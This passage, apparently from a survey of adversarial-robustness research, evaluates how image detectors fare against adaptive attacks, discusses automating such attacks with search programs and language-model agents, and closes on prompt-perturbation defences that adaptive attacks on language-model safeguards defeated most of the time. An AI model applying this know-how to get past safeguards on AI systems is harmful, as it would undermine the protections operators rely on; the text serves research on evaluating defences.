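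GeoDetect's results depend heavily on the attack. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues subtract 0.1 times the detector's score from the quantity the attack maximises, and compare this with an attack that leaves the score out. The rows below are from their tests on matching images with captions. CLIP and ALBEF are two of the models they protect, and Flickr30k is a collection of captioned photographs. "Neighbour distance" is the average distance to the ten nearest untampered embeddings. "Local dimension" estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

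| Model, score and attack target | AUC, unaware attack | AUC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, neighbour distance, image embedding | 1.000 | 0.612 |
| CLIP, local dimension, image embedding | 0.994 | 0.316 |
| ALBEF, neighbour distance, image embedding | 0.998 | 0.514 |
| ALBEF, local dimension, joint image-text embedding | 0.743 | 0.898 |

The first three rows don't support Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that GeoDetect remains robust and reliably separates adversarial from untampered examples. An AUC of 0.514 is close to guessing, and 0.316 is worse. Detection worked better in other settings. On a second collection, for instance, the local dimension score for CLIP kept an AUC of at least 0.838.

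In the last row, the attack that took account of the detector was easier to detect than the one that ignored it. An attacker who knows about a detector can always ignore it, so knowledge should never make the best attack worse. The result suggests that a weight of 0.1, or the objective itself, doesn't suit that setting. Two terms of Hu and colleagues' loss likewise sometimes made their attack easier to detect. A worst-case estimate should be no higher than the lower AUC in each row. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also ran an attack that alternates between the two goals, and report that GeoDetect withstood it.

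The figures for USAD instead measure the chance of detecting that a batch contains tampered images. With a perturbation budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, it flagged every batch of ten adversarial examples made with ordinary PGD. Against an adaptive attack that also minimised the test statistic, it flagged 82% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of twenty. By design, it flags up to 5% of untampered batches.

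The two parts of USAD did much worse on their own. When the attack targeted only the measure of spread, that measure's detection rate for batches of ten fell from 100% to 19%. The equivalent fall for the noise measure was from 49% to 39%. The combination may do better because images that look normal on one measure look unusual on the other. But Hu and colleagues gave the same explanation for their two-sided detector, when in fact the attack had failed to find images that passed both tests.

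A batch test also gives less protection against an attacker who needs only one success. When 40 of the 50 images in a batch were untampered, USAD flagged only 35% of batches, even though the other ten were not designed to evade it. Zhou and colleagues note that this rate approaches the false-alarm rate as the share of tampered images nears zero. They present the test as a way to monitor traffic and trigger other defences, which suits it better than deciding whether to accept a particular image.

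### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Much of a fair evaluation is repetitive, such as running the same attack with seven weights, several budgets and ten restarts. But Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they studied and each attack needed careful tuning.

A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) automated part of the task in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. Their program searches through combinations of known attack algorithms, loss functions and changes to the network, such as replacing a step that blocks gradients. Of the 24 defences they tried it on, it found clearly stronger attacks than AutoAttack for ten, and attacks that were about as strong or stronger for the rest. But the program can only combine components that someone has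 already included in the search, so it would find logit matching only if someone had included it.

Language models can also write new attack code. In 2023, Carlini devised an attack on a defence called AI-Guardian himself, then explained it to GPT-4, which wrote all the code. The attack reduced the defence's robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model, given published defences, can produce adversarial examples that defeat them. The agent that did best on simplified, exercise-style defences broke 75% of them, but only 13% of the defences in their original research code. An agent with a stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. The gap between exercises and real defences suggests that much of the difficulty lies in understanding and repairing research code, on top of knowing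 how the attacks work.

The 2020 claim therefore no longer holds in its strict form, since programs have carried out some adaptive attacks on published defences without human help. But in early 2025 they still failed on about four in five real defences. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so current ones would probably fail less often.

Automation helps an attacker more directly than it helps a defender. Anyone can check an agent's claimed success by testing the example it returns against the three conditions for a successful evasion. But an agent's failure is no better evidence that a defence is robust than a person's failure, because the agent may have chosen a poor objective or made a programming mistake. A designer who uses an agent to evaluate a defence still has to test the agent's attack on a problem with a known answer.

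### Instability tests on prompts

Similar tests for language models change a few characters or words in several copies of a prompt and compare the model's responses, because attack strings found by automatic search often stop working after small edits. As with images, a high detection rate on fragile strings is weak evidence that the test will stop an attacker who looks for wording that survives the edits. Other kinds of defence have also failed against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks on twelve language-model defences of various kinds and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.
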